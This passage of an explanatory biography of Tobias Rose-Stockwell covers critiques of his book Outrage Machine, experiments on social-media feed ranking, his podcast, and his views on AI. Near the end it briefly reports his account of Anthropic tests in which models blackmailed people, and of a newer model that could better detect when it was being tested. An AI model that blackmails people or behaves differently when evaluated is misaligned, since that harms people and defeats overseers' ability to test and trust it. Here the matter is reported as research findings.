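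McBain found the analysis "cogent and accessible" but much of it familiar, and the advice to readers "sensible if banal". She objected most to the proposal that algorithms should serve the most accurate information and put statistics above emotional anecdotes. "But who determines what's accurate?" she asked. She thought the proposal rested on a naive belief that people would find the answers if they stopped winding each other up. Many of their conflicts, she argued, are cultural, and code will not settle them.

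She does identify a gap with her question. Rose-Stockwell told Denizen that platforms already know what good information looks like, because it comes with sources. Sourcing can settle whether a quotation is genuine, but it helps much less in deciding which of two true stories deserves to be at the top of the feed.

Other reviewers also found the book's account of the problem stronger than its solutions. Kirkus Reviews considered the ideas solid but doubted that chronically angry people would admit to having a problem, and concluded that "the remedy remains elusive". Plough's reviewer argued that the problem lay in human pride, which no redesign can remove, and that the book's two short chapters of partly clichéd advice addressed it only superficially. Rose-Stockwell partly conceded that the advice was too short, telling Denizen that readers wanted more specific design changes and that he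 was writing a separate piece about them.

Two of the endorsements on Hachette Book Group's page for *Outrage Machine* (2023) come from people with ties to the book or its author. Haidt, who calls the book "vivid and unforgettable", wrote its foreword, and Tristan Harris, a founder of the Center for Humane Technology, is a friend of Rose-Stockwell's. The page also quotes Kirkus's praise for the "solid research" but omits its comment that a remedy is elusive.

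### Testing the argument on real feeds

Sixteen days after Outrage Machine came out, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published experiments directly relevant to the book. The researchers had changed the feeds of consenting users for three months around the 2020 US election and compared these users with others whose feeds stayed the same.

Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the effects of feed ranking in samples of 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram by giving some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content, both of which fit Rose-Stockwell's account. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which fits it less well. Their hostility towards the other party, views on issues and political knowledge did not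 measurably change.

In a second experiment, with another sample of about 23,000 Facebook users, the same team tested the effect of removing all reshared posts. Without reshares, people saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, so the share button does spread such material. But they also knew less about the news and were no less polarised. To test the filter bubble, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users, and found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

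These results are evidence against the idea that a feed quickly makes its user more partisan. They are weaker evidence about the damage Rose-Stockwell describes, which built up over a decade and also reached people through journalists and politicians. Changing one person's feed for three months does not undo those effects. Facebook had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the election, and Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that these measures made the ordinary ranked feed look better than usual.

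Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, further supported his argument. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that the platform's algorithm chose for several hundred users with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm chose more angry political posts and more posts attacking the other side, and users said they did not prefer the political posts it chose. This is good evidence that ranking by engagement favours provocation.

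Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such posts change how people feel. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign and used a browser extension to rearrange their feeds for ten days. A language model picked out posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down for some users and up for others. Even in that short time, seeing fewer of these posts made people slightly warmer towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount.

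A study by Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) may explain part of the difference from the Meta studies. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning ranking on increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction on some issues, but turning it off did not move them back. Users had started following activist accounts that the algorithm showed them, and kept following them after it was turned off. The Meta researchers, who switched ranking off, could therefore have missed an effect it had already had. Hostility between the parties did not change significantly in either direction. None of these experiments tested whether viral posts had changed the news.

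### Parties and organisations

Some political scientists think that feeds are the wrong place to look for the cause of polarisation. In *Considering the Assumptions of the Technocentric Model of Democratic Flourishing and Decay*, Livingston and Miller (2024) criticise a general explanation that closely resembles Rose-Stockwell's, in which profit-seeking platforms amplify extreme posts, these deepen people's biases, and polarisation follows. They grant that it has some merit but consider its psychology shaky. For example, a well-known 2010 study found that correcting conservatives' false beliefs about the Iraq War made the beliefs stronger, but the effect disappeared when other researchers later simplified the wording of the correction. Livingston and Miller also cite research in which polarisation rose most among the people least likely to use the internet, which counts against blaming feeds.

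Their alternative explanation focuses on organisations and draws on the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt, who argued that conservative parties depend on outside groups to mobilise voters and that democracy is in danger when a party can't control those groups. In the United States, they argue, the Republican Party now also has to deal with digital versions of these groups, such as the QAnon conspiracy movement and the "Stop the Steal" campaign against the 2020 election result. A hashtag or a Facebook group can do much of what an organisation does, which makes it harder for the party to separate itself from extremists. In this explanation, platforms matter because people organise on them, rather than because they change individual minds.

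Bluhm raised a similar objection with Rose-Stockwell for HRF. Freedom House, which rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, had recorded 17 straight years of democratic decline, and American partisanship had been getting worse since before the internet. Rose-Stockwell agreed that there were many causes, most of them older than social media, but still held that social media in its current forms was incompatible with democratic norms because it destroys shared understanding and trust. His own history of talk radio and cable news supports the concession, but he did not say how much of the decline he attributed to social media.

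## Public work and views on AI, 2023 to 2026

Two days after the HRF interview appeared, Rose-Stockwell spoke at the New York edition of the Oslo Freedom Forum, a series of events for dissidents, activists and technologists. It took place on 28 September 2023 at The Town Hall in Midtown Manhattan, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *Announcing the Oslo Freedom Forum in NY on Sept. 28* (2023). His talk was about the book and had the same title, with the subtitle "Curbing Big Tech Problematic Effects on Democracy" on the forum's page.

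The forum focuses mostly on dictatorships. HRF's introduction to the interview opened with Cambodia, where Prime Minister Hun Sen had used a team of Facebook trolls against opponents before the July 2023 election. Rose-Stockwell told HRF that social media gave authoritarian rulers "radically updated tools". He said that in democracies it disrupted the journalists who would normally expose propaganda.

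On 18 October 2023 he was one of ten speakers at the Oslo Freedom Forum's event in Taipei, which the forum's *OFF Taiwan 2023* calls the fourth in Taiwan. The forum published no title for his talk. Neither event was in Oslo, though the forum's name could suggest otherwise. The forum's biography of him still describes *Outrage Machine* as forthcoming, so the biography probably dates from before July 2023.

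### Into the Machine

Since September 2025, Rose-Stockwell's main public work has been *Into the Machine*, a podcast and newsletter. He publishes it through the newsletter service Substack and asks listeners to buy subscriptions so that he can spend more time on it. He also asks them to rate and share each episode, and admits the irony of criticising algorithms while depending on them to find an audience.

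He appears to work for himself. His undated profile on Qwoted, a site where journalists look for experts, lists his position as "Author at Author". His advisory role at OpenMind may have ended, since it appears in an older publisher's biography but not in the shorter one from Hachette Book Group. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology, has republished one of his episodes, but he has no known position there.

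The podcast, *Into The Machine with Tobias Rose-Stockwell*, had five numbered episodes by early 2026. Its listing dates the first, with Haidt, to 18 September 2025. Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, followed on 3 October and Tristan Harris on 31 October. In the fourth, Rose-Stockwell asked Justin McLeod, the founder of the dating app Hinge, about people who turn to AI for companionship. The fifth, on 30 January 2026, returned to social media. Chloé Valdary, a writer known for calming arguments on Twitter, explained why she had deleted an account with 110,000 followers, and they discussed who leads the conversation once moderate people leave. That episode is his latest dated work on record. Esther Perel, a psychotherapist he had announced as a guest, had not yet appeared.

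In his launch announcement, Rose-Stockwell wrote that newer AI systems were "far more influential than social media ever was". That was premature in 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, had about 800 million weekly users that October, while more than three billion people used Meta's apps every day. But he also meant that AI has a different kind of influence. A ranking algorithm chooses among posts that people have written, whereas a chatbot writes the answer itself, so users can let it think for them as well as choose what they read. He called this a transfer of power "from human brains to artificial ones".

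According to the notes for the Haidt episode, people who delegate writing, thinking and decisions to machines lose the ability to make original judgements. An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) partly supports this. They gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students maths practice with or without a chatbot, then an exam without it. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems but scored 17 per cent lower on the exam than students who had practised without one. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and about as well on the exam as those who had practised without a chatbot, which suggests that the harm depends on the chatbot's design.

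### Cheap fakes

Rose-Stockwell's first dated statement on generative AI is in *Ghost in the Machine* (Publishers Weekly, 29 May 2023). He predicted that within about a year most people would be unable to tell whether a person or a machine had made something. Because the cost of deepfakes was "approaching zero", he expected a sudden jump in their number and quality. He also worried that people were relying on systems whose workings they barely understood. He didn't think these systems were sentient, but said nobody could be very confident about it.

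Rose-Stockwell told HRF that September that a democracy needs some false information, because people have to practise telling true from false, but that the ratio of bad information to good becomes dangerous when it gets too high. His worry about the effort needed to produce stories follows from this view. Generative AI makes a false story less work to produce, while a true one still takes a reporter's time.

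The prediction was roughly right. It had already come true for faces by 2022, when Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that people did no better than chance at telling generated faces from photographs. In a 2024 study by Di Cooke and colleagues, nearly 1,300 people judged a mixture of real and synthetic images, video and audio, also with accuracy close to chance. The evidence for text was less clear. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in May 2024 that, after five-minute chats, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real humans to be human 67 per cent of the time.

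By October 2025 he was making a stronger claim. Meta had just released Vibes, a feed of AI-made videos, and OpenAI had released Sora, an app that people were using to make deepfakes of their friends. In the Harris episode, he said that it might now be "impossible to tell" whether anything on social media was true. This goes too far. Even if viewers cannot tell from a clip alone whether a machine made it, they can still check who posted it and whether a news agency has reported the event. Harris gave a similar answer, saying he expected people to pay less attention to the content and more to who had earned their trust over the years.

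### The "last human election"

In the same 2023 interview, Rose-Stockwell repeated a remark by Harris that 2024 might be "the last human election", because after that voters would find it too hard to tell a politician's real words from fakes. Rose-Stockwell didn't say how far he agreed.

In January 2024, an early case seemed to confirm this. Thousands of New Hampshire voters got phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. But reporters exposed the fake before the polls opened, and Biden won easily.

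Research on that year's elections gives the fear little support. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, reviews the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. It concludes that other factors, such as politicians' own willingness to mislead, mattered much more than AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

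Kapoor and Narayanan had explained in 2023 why they expected this. In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they argued that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce but gives its producers no new abilities. The hard part is getting people to see and believe a fake. Their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, discusses a hoax image shared by several verified Twitter accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. Twitter had recently started selling verification to anyone, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought this mattered more than the software used to make the image.

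This is the best objection to Rose-Stockwell's fear of easily made fakes, and his own book supports it. In *Outrage Machine*, he attributes the damage to ranking and one-click sharing, which affect how far a post spreads regardless of who made it. If that is right, a flood of fakes is dangerous mainly where platforms spread it, and the remedies he proposed for outrage would also work on fakes.

### The conversation with Tristan Harris

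The Center for Humane Technology, which Harris founded, carried the *Into the Machine* episode on its own podcast on 13 November 2025 (Center for Humane Technology, *Feed Drop*, 2025). In his introduction, Rose-Stockwell said that he and Harris did not agree on everything, and disclosed a close personal connection to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A list of quotations above the transcript in Your Undivided Attention's *Feed Drop* (2025) credits Rose-Stockwell with comparing AI to a nuclear bomb that would also cure cancer, but the surrounding conversation indicates that Harris said this.

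Rose-Stockwell opened by pointing out that share prices had risen while job openings fell since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. He called this the first such divergence in modern history and connected it with investors' bets that AI would soon replace workers. The timing weakens that connection, because job openings in the United States peaked in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release and just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates. The official count of openings also goes back only to December 2000, so it can't confirm that the divergence was the first in modern history.

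He then challenged Harris on business models. For a decade, Harris had blamed advertising for the harm done by social media. ChatGPT, however, was funded by subscriptions and designed to be useful, so Rose-Stockwell asked what its makers were doing wrong. The contrast didn't last long, as OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT.

Rose-Stockwell was more optimistic than Harris about AI's effect on work. He cited studies in which AI brought junior workers up to an average level but slowed down experts, and called it "quite an egalitarian technology". He didn't name the studies, but two well-known ones fit. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant made novice customer-support agents 34 per cent more productive and barely helped experienced ones. The research group METR found in 2025 that 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer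 with AI tools, although those tools were much weaker than today's. Both studies covered people who already had jobs, but employers may need fewer beginners if each one gets more done. In another 2025 study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to others. Harris cited this as a 13 per cent loss of entry-level work, which is broader than the finding.

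Rose-Stockwell said that companies should make sure AI tools are safe before releasing them to the widest audience. He thought Anthropic's approach was sensible. The company builds some of the most capable models, tests them aggressively for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds, and he didn't see how anyone could do that testing without such a company. But he also saw a weakness, because when Claude refused one of his requests, he immediately went to ChatGPT, which would answer. He had made the same point about WhatsApp and Telegram and concluded that government had to set the rules, but on AI he mostly asked Harris what the rules should be.

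Harris argued that OpenAI's incentives come less from subscriptions than from its stated mission of building artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can. More users bring more revenue and data, which attract the investors and engineers who make the next model possible. This gives the company a reason to keep people talking to its chatbot, for example by ending each answer with an offer to do something more. To repay the investment, he said, AI companies will have to take over work that people are now paid for, and the wages will go to the companies instead.

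Rose-Stockwell did not think the people running AI companies were evil. In his view, each believed that someone would build the technology anyway and that rivals would use it worse, so racing ahead felt like a duty. He praised Anthropic for publishing evidence that its models would blackmail people in tests, but warned that the company's reputation could make the whole race look safer than it was. He said the newest model blackmailed less often but was better at detecting when it was being tested.

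Harris wanted companies to build narrow systems for science, medicine and teaching instead of a general superintelligence. He called for laws on liability, whistleblowers, mandatory testing and children's use of AI companions. His organisation was designing tests that simulate a person using a chatbot for a year or two and measure how dependent the person becomes. Rose-Stockwell had asked for principles that a product manager could apply directly, similar to those he had offered platforms in 2018.

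Because the race is international, Harris also wanted a minimal agreement between the United States and China. As evidence that one was possible, he said that President Xi had personally asked President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and American officials had been pressing for such a commitment for months. Harris's other precedent was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The two men agreed that it had worked because cheap substitutes were available. Narrow AI is a less complete substitute, since a tutoring program is of little use to a company that wants to automate work in general.

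Rose-Stockwell presented the libertarian argument that AI is like electricity and that restricting it takes power away from consumers, but he called Harris's proposals pragmatic. His main doubt came from his work on social media. Harris's plan depended on people seeing the same danger and choosing together to avoid it, and Rose-Stockwell said people no longer shared enough facts to do that. Harris conceded that he might be relying on an outdated idea of how a society reaches agreement. He said a disaster that everyone watched at the same time was one of the few things that could still create a shared reality, and he did not want to wait for one.
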